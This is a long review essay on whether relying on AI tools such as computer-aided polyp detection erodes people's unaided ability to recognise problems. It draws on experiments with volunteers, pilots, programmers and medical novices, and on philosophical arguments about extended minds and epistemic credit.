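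Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, later ran three more experiments with almost the same task. The last of these had 243 online volunteers, some of whom never saw the AI's suggestions. The table shows the share of samples that people misclassified in the three experiments that allow the clearest comparisons, counting only the type that the AI always got wrong:

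| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of 2023 | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third of 2023 | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| Third of 2026 | With AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | With AI and a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

Some of the errors stopped as soon as the AI was off, so people had made them by following its labels, but the rest persisted. In the second experiment of 2023, the error rate was 29 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and a gap of 13 points remained after the AI was off. In the 2026 experiment, 18 points of a 31-point increase remained among people who had received no warning. In the third experiment of 2023, nearly all of the increase remained.

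This is good evidence of mis-skilling, because people repeated the AI's error on new cases when they no longer had its help. It also fits the definition of a loss of unaided recognition, at least for one type of sample and for a short time, because those who had relied on the AI did worse alone than similar people who had not.

Using the AI seems to have wrongly shifted where participants drew the line between healthy and diseased tissue (their response criterion, in signal detection theory) much more than it reduced their ability to see the difference (their discrimination). If the AI had made them worse at judging which colour was more common, they should also have made more mistakes on the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells and 40% light. In the second experiment of 2023, they misclassified only 2% of those, about the same as the 3% in the group without AI. On samples with equal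 numbers of dark and light cells, which they had not seen before, they classified an average of 2.91 out of five in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.15 in the other group.

Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors lasted either because participants needed time to start looking carefully again or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. The results favour the second explanation. If participants had still been looking carelessly, they should have made more mistakes on other difficult samples too, and improved as they got used to working alone. In the third experiment of 2023, their error rate did not change significantly between the first and second halves of the unaided phase.

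In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's suggestions, but knowing that it made mistakes did not fully protect people from error. Nor did practising alone first, since the error rate of those who began without AI rose from 7% to 37% once they had it.

Warnings may help somewhat. In the second 2026 experiment, with 198 people, some participants read a message that AI can be biased and make mistakes. When they later worked alone, they misclassified about 14% of the relevant samples, compared with about 28% for those who had not read it. In the third experiment, the gap was smaller (15% compared with 24%) and could have been due to chance, and the warning made little difference while the AI was on.

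It is unclear how far these results apply to clinicians. All the experiments come from one research group, and participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier, in a practice session of as few as 12 images. A radiologist with years of experience may be harder to mislead. Participants also had to classify every image, so they never had to search for a problem or notice one that might not be there. They worked alone immediately after working with the AI, so nobody knows whether they would still have applied the wrong rule the next day. Vicente and Matute describe the AI's influence as long-term, but their last experiment took an average of only 13 minutes.

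The same kind of learning could also be useful, for example when a hospital uses AI to train residents. Participants picked up a wrong rule because the AI was consistently wrong about one type of sample. If it had been consistently right about something they did not know, they might have learned that instead.

Clinicians may learn from AI in this way. According to Vicente and Matute, Kwong and colleagues described a group of clinicians who changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This could have made them better or worse at their jobs, depending on how good those criteria were.

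### Evidence and warnings

Many articles discuss AI and deskilling in medicine, but few measure anyone's skill. The systematic part of *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* covers 22 publications, found by searching three databases and following up citations. Six were interview studies, 16 were reviews, essays or opinion pieces, and none was an experiment on clinicians.

The review lists 17 concerns from these publications, and some are easy to mistake for findings. One is a "decrease in diagnostic accuracy", for which the review cites two opinion pieces, an essay and a review that draws lessons from automation in other fields. Some of the publications treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling, and others treat it as the result.

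Several of the warnings are plausible enough to test. In pathology, Nakagawa and colleagues worry that if AI handles all the simple cases, future pathologists will be unfamiliar with most of the lesions they are supposed to recognise. Never seeing those cases could harm their skills more than seeing them with a prompt. One participant in an interview study said that clinicians gain expertise from the number and difficulty of their cases rather than from years in the job. A tool that reduced their caseload could therefore slow their learning even if it never gave a wrong answer.

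*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI, the Polish study of colonoscopy. It does not include the Japanese and Norwegian studies, which also measured unaided work but found no clear decline. If the search was otherwise thorough, nobody has yet shown that using AI makes clinicians worse at recognising problems unaided when they read scans, examine skin or tissue samples, or respond to alarms about deteriorating patients.

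Other articles sometimes make the evidence sound stronger or broader than it is. Monteith and colleagues write that physicians may continue to use an AI's biased recommendations when they work alone, but they cite a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute that tested students and online volunteers. They also warn that skill decay may begin quickly as physicians rely more on AI, citing an article on the American Council on Science and Health's website and a preprint about people's inaccurate beliefs about skill decay.

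van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, uses the Polish study to argue that psychologists could lose diagnostic skill, and describes its result as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. However, the study measured how often clinicians found adenomas, not how often their diagnoses were correct, and the fall was six percentage points rather than 6%. van Zyl does make clear that a similar decline among psychologists is only a possibility. But spotting a growth on a video is so different from diagnosing depression in a conversation that the Polish result says little about how likely that is.

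In its guidance, AHRQ, a US government agency concerned with healthcare quality, similarly says that a radiologist who uses AI, for example, may gradually lose confidence or proficiency in reading scans without it. The agency cites no study in which this happened.

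## Evidence from aviation, navigation, accounting and programming

Airline pilots and accountants relied on automation long before hospitals began to use AI, so any harm to their skills has had more time to appear. But much of the research on occupations outside medicine tests whether people can still carry out a task, such as landing a plane by hand, rather than whether they can notice a problem. A pilot could get worse at flying by hand without getting worse at noticing a faulty instrument, or the reverse. The most useful studies are therefore those in which people had to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

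### Pilots without their alerts

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both kinds of skill. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the alerts that warn crews about failed instruments, then introduced three failures.

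In one failure, the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, and in another, the heading indicator showed the wrong direction. Both times, other instruments still gave correct readings. In the last failure, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out anything unusual.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
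|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures, even though a system normally does this for them, but they diagnosed only 37. They mostly had trouble identifying the fault, whereas the main worry about CADe is that clinicians will stop noticing polyps.

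The figure of 47 may overstate how well the pilots recognised problems unaided, though. Casner and colleagues report whether each pilot said that something was wrong, but not how soon. Twelve pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they set off a separate altitude alarm, and 15 followed the false airspeed until the stall warning shook the controls. Some of these pilots may have spoken up only after these warnings prompted them.

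The pilots could still fly well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew this way towards the airport, they strayed off course only once in 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

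The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Four read a lower altitude from the chart and said it aloud, but then failed to descend to it. This looks like the lack of sensitivity to occasion that Perkins and colleagues describe, because the pilots knew what to do but did not notice when it was time to do it.

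Mind-wandering may explain some of these errors. About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

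Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let it run while they think about something else. But some people's minds wander more than others', and those people might make more mistakes whether or not they had spent years with automation. With 16 pilots, the correlations are also very imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

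A bigger problem is that the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so they could not show that the pilots had lost any skill. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for how automation affects skill, which makes this evidence sound stronger than it is.

Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did test pilots before and after a gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft had barely declined, but their mental skills, which include recognising abnormal situations, had declined significantly. This is better evidence of loss, but those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still watch the instruments on every flight.

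*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a landing approach flown without automatic guidance. Their precision differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. Leonidov (2025) reports in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that too little manual flying experience contributed to several incidents and accidents. Both papers are about how well pilots fly by hand, so they provide little evidence about whether pilots would notice a fault.

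Applying the simulator results to CADe assumes that watching instruments is like searching an image, but the two differ in important ways. A faulty altimeter usually disagrees with another altimeter, so a pilot has more than one chance to spot it, whereas a clinician looking for a flat polyp has no second reading to compare. Instrument failures are also rare, so pilots would get little practice at noticing them even without alerts. Clinicians would see polyps every week, so CADe might deprive them of more practice than automation deprives pilots of.

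### Drivers and accountants

Satellite navigation tells drivers where to turn, so they no longer need to look for the church or petrol station that marks the turning. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory, and that their memory declined faster over three years. The first result came from 50 regular drivers, who had to find their way through virtual environments without GPS. Only 13 of them returned for the second test.

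The first result could mean that GPS weakens spatial memory or that people with poor spatial memory use GPS more. Following the same people over time makes the first explanation more plausible, but in a group of only 13, one or two unusual cases can produce a strong trend.

GPS may weaken people's memory for routes without stopping them from noticing landmarks. A driver who cannot retrace a journey may never have noticed a church along the way, or she may remember the church but not which way she turned there. Researchers could test which is true by showing her photographs of places she had passed, mixed with places she had not, and then asking her to put the familiar ones in order. If she recognised the places but could not order them, she had noticed the landmarks but not learned the route.

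Neither ability is quite the same as recognising a problem. The closest equivalent for a driver would be noticing that the GPS had sent her the wrong way. Applying the result to CADe means assuming that people who stop attending to their surroundings also stop noticing when something in them is wrong. That is plausible, but spatial memory tests don't measure it.

Research on other tools is more favourable. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at both calculation and problem-solving. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may partly be because people whose memory is failing stop using their phones. The calculator result is harder to dismiss, but a student with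 a calculator still has to recognise the kind of problem and choose the calculation, and CADe takes over part of that step.

The accounting evidence comes from a single firm. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe accountants who had long relied on software to manage fixed assets. This work involves tracking things like buildings and machines and spreading their cost over the years the firm uses them. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work themselves.

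Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that reliance on the software made staff and managers complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence, and checked its results less carefully. Each lapse made the others worse, and nobody noticed the loss of competence while the software was running.

The accountants had mostly lost knowledge of how to do a task. Their ability to spot errors probably suffered too, because someone who does not know how to calculate an asset's yearly loss of value is unlikely to notice a wrong figure. The study did not give them faulty accounts to check, so it did not test this. The software had also done the whole job, whereas clinicians using CADe still examine every patient themselves, so their skill should be less at risk. The case is most relevant to AI because it shows that a loss of skill can stay hidden until the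 automation is gone.

### Finding errors in code

Programmers spend much of their time looking for errors, and many now use AI that can write code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

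Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Both groups could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. They had to find and explain errors, say what pieces of code did, and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

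People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme included the research, reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance.

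The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding points about Trio that the quiz also tested. This is never-skilling rather than deskilling, since none of the participants had known the library before.

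The result on errors is less certain than the overall result because the researchers had not planned to compare question types. A question about faulty code also tells people to look for a fault, so it works a little like Gick and Holyoak's hint. The researchers could have tested unaided recognition by giving participants code to extend, without telling them it contained an error, and recording who noticed.

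This assistant differs from CADe in how it affects the user's supply of examples to learn from. When AI writes correct code, the programmer never sees the errors she would otherwise have made, so she cannot learn from them. CADe shows a clinician more polyps than she would have found alone, so it should not reduce her supply of examples, though she may get less practice at searching. A closer programming equivalent to CADe would be a tool that marks suspicious lines in code the programmer has written herself.

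By watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
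| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI, while the 12 in the other groups averaged 33%. But nobody assigned people to these groups. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or able to begin with, and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

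The same caution applies to the bottom row, which comes closest to outsourced recognition. These four people relied on AI to find their errors, and they learned the least and were the slowest. They may have learned little because the AI found their errors, or they may have turned to it so often because they were already struggling.

Junior developers have similar worries. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most participants said they learned less deeply through AI than through reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers had stopped asking senior colleagues basic questions about how to write something, because AI answered them. These are participants' impressions of their own learning, and the study did not test whether they had become worse at finding errors.

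Newer coding tools can plan, write and test a program with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with these tools than with a chat assistant, because they would not even have to work out what to ask. This seems likely for anyone who accepts the code without reading it. Someone who reviews it line by line might get more practice at finding errors than when writing their own code. Shen and Tamkin's experiment did not test either case.

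The pilot studies showed how hard it can be to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure the group worked unaided.

### Giving up sooner

People can also miss problems because they stop looking too soon. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short period with AI makes people quicker to give up. Its three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension, involved 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for the answers while they practised. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants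 could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on answering correctly.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the second experiment's difference in skipping. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they used a test before practice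 to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

Secret use of AI could also have distorted the results. The researchers asked participants not to use outside help when they worked alone, but programmers in the pilot studies often ignored such requests. Anyone in the comparison group who cheated from the start might have kept cheating on the final problems, which would make the group that lost its AI look worse.

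In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. That gap may be because people who preferred hints were already better at fractions, or more determined. The same was probably true of people who had chosen not to use the AI at all. They solved 89%, well above the 77% for those who never had it, although both groups had practised without help. All the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

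These experiments are relevant to what Perkins and colleagues call inclination, but they did not test recognition, because the participants had each problem in front of them. A clinician used to quick help may stop searching healthy-looking tissue sooner. Because the experiments took only about 15 minutes, they also make it more believable that the clinicians in Poland became less attentive within three months.

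The comparison is limited because clinicians have a much stronger reason to persist than online volunteers, who lose nothing by skipping a fraction problem. A clinician who skips a fold may miss a cancer. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Jolakoski and colleagues likewise say that early research on AI in general has not established a decline that persists once the help is gone.

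### Learning from the AI

In other experiments, people did no worse after working with AI, and sometimes did better. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they competed for 64 discs. The 111 players with an AI assistant averaged 27.3 discs in the assisted round, compared with 21.5 for the 100 players without one. The assisted group had no reliable advantage in the rounds they played alone. Similarly, the gains Norway's less experienced clinicians made with CADe did not last.

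Players who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). They may have learned less because they relied on it more, or weaker players may have needed to rely on it more.

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans at a teaching hospital in China. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned novices to use AI during training, while diagnosing cases afterwards, both times, or never. Those who had trained with AI were later more accurate, even when they worked without it.

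The second experiment is closer to everyday use, because the novices diagnosed cases with AI and then went on without it. They correctly diagnosed 87.7% of the later, unaided cases, compared with 77.8% for novices who had never had AI, so they had learned from working with it.

He et al. think their results differ from those of the experiments by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin because the AI gave people a different kind of help. Someone who receives a finished answer can use it without understanding the problem. An AI that highlights a feature on a scan and estimates how likely it is to be cancer shows novices what to look at and what it means. Beginners especially need this because they don't yet know which features matter, so they learn little from searching alone. He et al. also cite a study of professional Go players, who made better unaided decisions in tournaments after studying the moves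 of an AI stronger than any human. Go resembles chess, where skill depends heavily on stored patterns.

The lung-scan experiments are a better guide to CADe's effects than the ones with fractions or code, at least for trainees, because CADe's boxes also show people where to look. We can't infer from them what would happen to an experienced clinician, who has more skill to lose. The novices also knew they were looking for signs of lung cancer, so the experiments did not test whether they would notice a tumour on a scan taken for another reason.

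These results are consistent with those of Vicente and Matute, whose volunteers learned an AI's mistake. In both cases, people kept using what they had learned from the AI when they worked without its help.

People who learn from the same AI may also start to make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors read every scan and each misses 20% of cancers. Together they will miss 4% if their errors are unrelated, but 20%, the same as one doctor alone, if they miss the same cancers. In He and colleagues' first experiment, using AI during training led to more shared errors than using it during the later cases. In the second, novices who had worked through earlier cases with AI made fewer shared errors once they were alone. The timing of the help may therefore affect how useful a second reader is, as well as how accurate each reader becomes.

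## Whether the loss matters if the AI is always there

Researchers test whether people have lost a skill by taking the AI away. If a hospital never takes it away, a clinician's unaided detection rate for polyps may matter little. Her patients need their polyps found, whether by her or by the software. If the two together find more than she ever found alone, it is not obvious that anyone is worse off.

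### The case for indifference

People have been handing mental work to tools for thousands of years. Plato objected that writing would weaken memory, but as Margondai and colleagues point out, few people now think that literacy has weakened the human mind. Students who used calculators also became better at mathematics. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that such tools have often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise, rather than to think less. They think the danger is "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over judgement without working out what they still need to do themselves, rather than the loss of a skill as such.

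The comparison between CADe and a calculator is weak. CADe takes over part of the recognising, and its users still have to find the polyps it misses, whereas a calculator gives the right answer practically every time. Margondai and colleagues suggest that chatbots differ from calculators in another way, because they take over the composing of ideas as well as storage and arithmetic, but they call this a hypothesis with little support so far.

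In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make the more ambitious argument that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip but remembers the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They say that a process outside the head is thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

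On this view, testing a clinician without CADe is like testing Otto without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers expect people to do worse when they lose a tool of this kind, just as they would if they lost part of the brain. They also expect that when people learn with a tool, their brains develop in ways that complement it. A fall in unaided skill could therefore be a sign that a clinician has adapted well. The tool also doesn't have to be available every minute. Otto still has his belief about where the museum is when he is in the shower without his notebook, just as Inga still has hers when she is asleep and cannot consult her memory.

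But CADe fits Otto's case poorly. His notebook counts as part of his memory because he rarely acts without consulting it, can get at it easily and automatically believes what he reads there. A clinician in a well-equipped hospital could meet the first two conditions, but she should not meet the third. CADe draws boxes around bubbles and harmless folds, and if she believed every box she would remove healthy tissue. Margondai and colleagues similarly say that people ought to check chatbots' answers. Clark and Chalmers set these conditions for beliefs and demand less of other mental processes, so CADe might still count as part of her search. Even so, if a tool is part of someone's mind, losing it is a kind of injury, which is a reason to worry more about what happens when it fails.

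Many philosophers reject the idea that thinking can extend outside the head. *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4* (Vaesen, 2010) summarises an objection from Adams and Aizawa, who argue that processes inside and outside the head work too differently to be the same kind of thing. They add that real thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas external processes have only the meaning people give them. A hospital does not have to settle this, because the argument that the loss doesn't matter requires only the weaker claim that the combined performance of person and tool is what matters.

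### Who deserves the credit?

In virtue epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge, philosophers ask whether people's true beliefs result from their own abilities. According to one influential theory, a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right. A bad archer who hits a boar only because the wind blew his arrow back on course deserves no credit for the hit. If a clinician finds a polyp because software drew a box around it, the theory seems to imply either that she still deserves credit for getting it right or that she does not know the polyp is there.

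Vaesen thinks people can have knowledge without deserving much credit for it. His example is Sissi, who inspects X-ray images of luggage at an airport. The work is monotonous, and he cites a book reporting that inspectors' performance drops by almost half after 30 minutes. To keep her alert, her new scanner sometimes adds a fake image of a forbidden object, and when she clicks on it, a message explains that it was a test. One day she spots a real bomb that she would have missed with the old scanner. She knows the bomb is there, but her eyesight and training haven't changed. The scanner's design made the difference, so Vaesen gives most of the credit to the engineer who designed it.

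One reply is that Sissi and the engineer can share the credit. Vaesen answers that the theory would then count some lucky true beliefs as knowledge. Suppose someone mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and by luck a real one is hidden behind a rock. Her eyesight contributed to this true belief too, but she doesn't know there is a sheep. To exclude such cases, the theory has to require that ability be the main explanation of the success, which excludes Sissi as well. It could still include her if the scanner counted as part of her mind, as Clark and Chalmers might say. Kelp (2011) argues that cases like Sissi's raise no new problem and that several versions of the theory can handle them in familiar ways.

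Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, allows a person full credit for what she learns through a tool, provided she has integrated it with her other abilities. What the tool tells her must influence what she remembers and where she looks next, and she must respond when it conflicts with her other evidence. A clinician might see a box around a fold she has just inspected, look again and decide that the software is wrong. She would probably qualify for full credit, but a clinician who removed whatever was in the box would not. According to *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?*, Pritchard's earlier work also requires the person to take responsibility for what she believes.

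It makes no difference to a patient whether the doctor or the software finds a polyp, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether a trainee is ready to work alone, because a good record with computer-aided detection (CADe) may be due in large part to the software.

### When the AI is absent

The simplest reply to the case for indifference is that the AI will sometimes be missing. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a clinician found adenomas in 28% of her patients before her hospital introduced CADe. She now finds them in 34% with it, but in only 22% without it. If she does a share p of her examinations without the software, her average rate is

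average = 34% × (1 − p) + 22% × p

The average equals her old 28% when p is one-half, so her patients as a group do better than before the software arrived as long as it works for more than half of her examinations.

| Share of examinations without CADe | Average if her unaided rate falls to 22% | Average if it stays at 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 5% | 33.4% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 31.6% | 32.8% |
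| 50% | 28.0% | 31.0% |

This is a strong argument for using CADe but a weaker one for neglecting the skill, because a hospital can use the software and still try to preserve the skill. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns. If 5% of examinations are unaided, the loss makes a difference of 0.3 percentage points, or three patients in every 1,000. If 20% are unaided, the difference is 12 in every 1,000. Whether that justifies extra training depends on what the training costs.

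The result depends on how much the software is assumed to help. In Poland, clinicians found adenomas in only about 25% of patients on days with AI. If that were the true rate with the software, the average would be below 28% however rarely the software was unavailable. The calculation also fixes the unaided rate at 22%, although it would probably depend on how often the clinician practises without the software.

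An average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same software and together do 10,000 colonoscopies a week. The software is unavailable 2% of the time, or about a week a year, and this yearly average is the same whether the hospitals lose it at different times or all at once. If they lose it at different times, about two are without it on a typical day, and they can postpone examinations or send urgent patients elsewhere. If a faulty update disables it everywhere for one week, no other hospital has working software for those urgent patients. Clinicians would find adenomas in about 2,200 patients that week, compared with 2,800 if they had kept their old skill and 3,400 with the software.

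Unaided skill is most valuable in urgent work where many people depend on the same system. Most colonoscopies can wait a week if the AI is unavailable, but a pilot with a failed instrument can't wait, and neither can a nurse whose monitoring system has stopped warning her about deteriorating patients. Unaided skill is also valuable when a shared system gets worse without stopping, because nobody knows to look more carefully.

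### When the AI is wrong

Even software that never breaks down may miss some of what it was built to find, and it will usually miss anything else. CADe marks polyps, so a clinician who looks only where it draws boxes could overlook an inflamed patch of bowel or a bleeding vessel.

A clinician can catch what the AI misses only if she misses different problems. Suppose the AI misses 10% of problems and a clinician working alone misses 20%. If their misses are independent, she also misses 20% of the problems the AI misses, so together they miss 2% (0.10 × 0.20). If she notices only what the AI flags, they miss 10%, the same as the AI alone. The 2% also depends on her accepting every correct flag, which people don't always do.

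Misses are independent if the clinician is no more likely to miss a problem when the AI has missed it. They are probably not independent, because a flat polyp in poor light is hard for both to spot. In the experiment with short colonoscopy videos, people and software were mostly slowest to find the same polyps. The invented figures below show what happens when some problems are hard for both. Within each row, the misses are independent.

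| | Share of problems | AI misses | Clinician misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5.8% |

The AI and the clinician each miss as many problems as before, but together they miss almost three times as many, nearly all of them hard cases.

So her value as a second observer depends on how many of the AI's misses she catches, not on how many problems she finds overall. If her own miss rate rose from 20% to 30% and her misses stayed independent of the AI's, together they would miss 3% of problems instead of 2%. If she still found 80% of problems but missed every one the AI missed, they would miss 10%. Coming to miss the same problems as the AI could therefore do more harm than a moderate loss of skill, and a test of her overall detection rate would not reveal it.

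Some evidence supports this expectation. The volunteers who copied an AI's mistakes kept making them when they no longer had its help. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of how people and AI work together, describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which people who worked with AI could lose their "unique knowledge", the things they knew and the AI did not. Fügener and colleagues compared these people to "borgs", the science-fiction species that share one mind, and found that they did not notice the change.

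People may also lose confidence in their ability to check an answer. Across three survey waves in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people's confidence in solving difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, and their confidence in verifying the answers fell too. The paper interprets this as an erosion of skill, but it measured how people felt about their abilities, and some of them may have become more realistic.

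People who think the loss doesn't matter can answer that human checking is often less useful than it seems. Germenis cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to a large language model did not do significantly better than doctors using conventional resources, while the model alone did better than both groups. Margondai and colleagues find that people and AI together often perform worse than the better of the two alone. If a clinician overrules the AI mostly when it is right, keeping her in charge could harm patients. This is a good argument against assuming that any human check is useful, but a hospital still has to find out which of the AI's answers are wrong. To do that, it needs a person or another system that makes different mistakes from the AI.

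### Is self-reliance valuable in itself?

The reasons given so far for keeping the skill depend on its usefulness to patients. Bainbridge's worry about automated plants also depends on the usefulness of skills, as does van de Sande and colleagues' more relaxed view of "skill reallocation". Neither argument gives a reason to keep a skill that nobody could ever need again.

Some people think the loss would matter even if the AI were always there. Pritchard defends a version of this view for intellectual virtues, such as being observant, open-minded or careful about evidence, but not for skills such as spotting polyps. He says a sensible person might willingly give up a skill that was no longer useful and took a lot of work to maintain, but would never willingly give up an intellectual virtue. These virtues involve wanting the truth and reflecting on how to reach it, and he thinks they are plausibly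 part of a good life rather than just a means to one.

Pritchard also argues that a tool can extend a person's abilities but not her virtues. He imagines a child whose wearable device gives her instant access to reliable facts. She may know far more than any earlier generation did, but he thinks her education has failed if she never questions those facts or uses them to investigate anything. A clinician could use CADe for every patient and still be observant if she thought about when to trust it and kept looking for what it might have missed.

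Inattention is probably easier to cure, but on Pritchard's view it would be a more serious cause of the fall in Poland than forgetting what flat polyps look like, which reverses the usual ranking. Clinicians who had stopped caring whether they found polyps on their own would have lost part of a virtue, whereas those who had forgotten would have lost a skill, which he thinks people can sometimes do without.

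Clark and Chalmers give a reason to doubt that self-reliance has this special value. They conclude that Otto is best understood as a system that includes his notebook, so when he relies on it he is relying on part of himself. If they are right, doing without tools is no more admirable than doing without one's memory. Pritchard can accept much of this because he agrees that tools can become part of a person's abilities. The remaining disagreement is whether the reflection that governs those abilities has to be the person's own. How much unaided practice a hospital should pay for depends almost entirely on the instrumental reasons, since neither argument helps determine the amount.

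### When the thing to be recognised changes

A skill can also lose its use because doctors no longer need to recognise the same things. Germenis gives the example of breast cancer, which doctors once classified mainly by the organ it affected and now divide into molecular subtypes that respond to different treatments. In some blood cancers, sensitive tests can detect traces of disease that nobody could learn to notice by looking, because the patient has no symptoms and meets the usual criteria for remission.

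If most of medicine went this way, recognising problems unaided would be like navigating by the stars on a ship with satellite navigation. It might be needed in an emergency, but it would no longer be central to the job. Germenis does not go this far. He says the older skills are no longer enough but remain necessary, because doctors still have to recognise patterns, choose between possible diagnoses and talk to patients. He wants doctors to use disease categories competently while knowing that the categories may change. Testing them on their old tasks without AI would not show whether they can do this.

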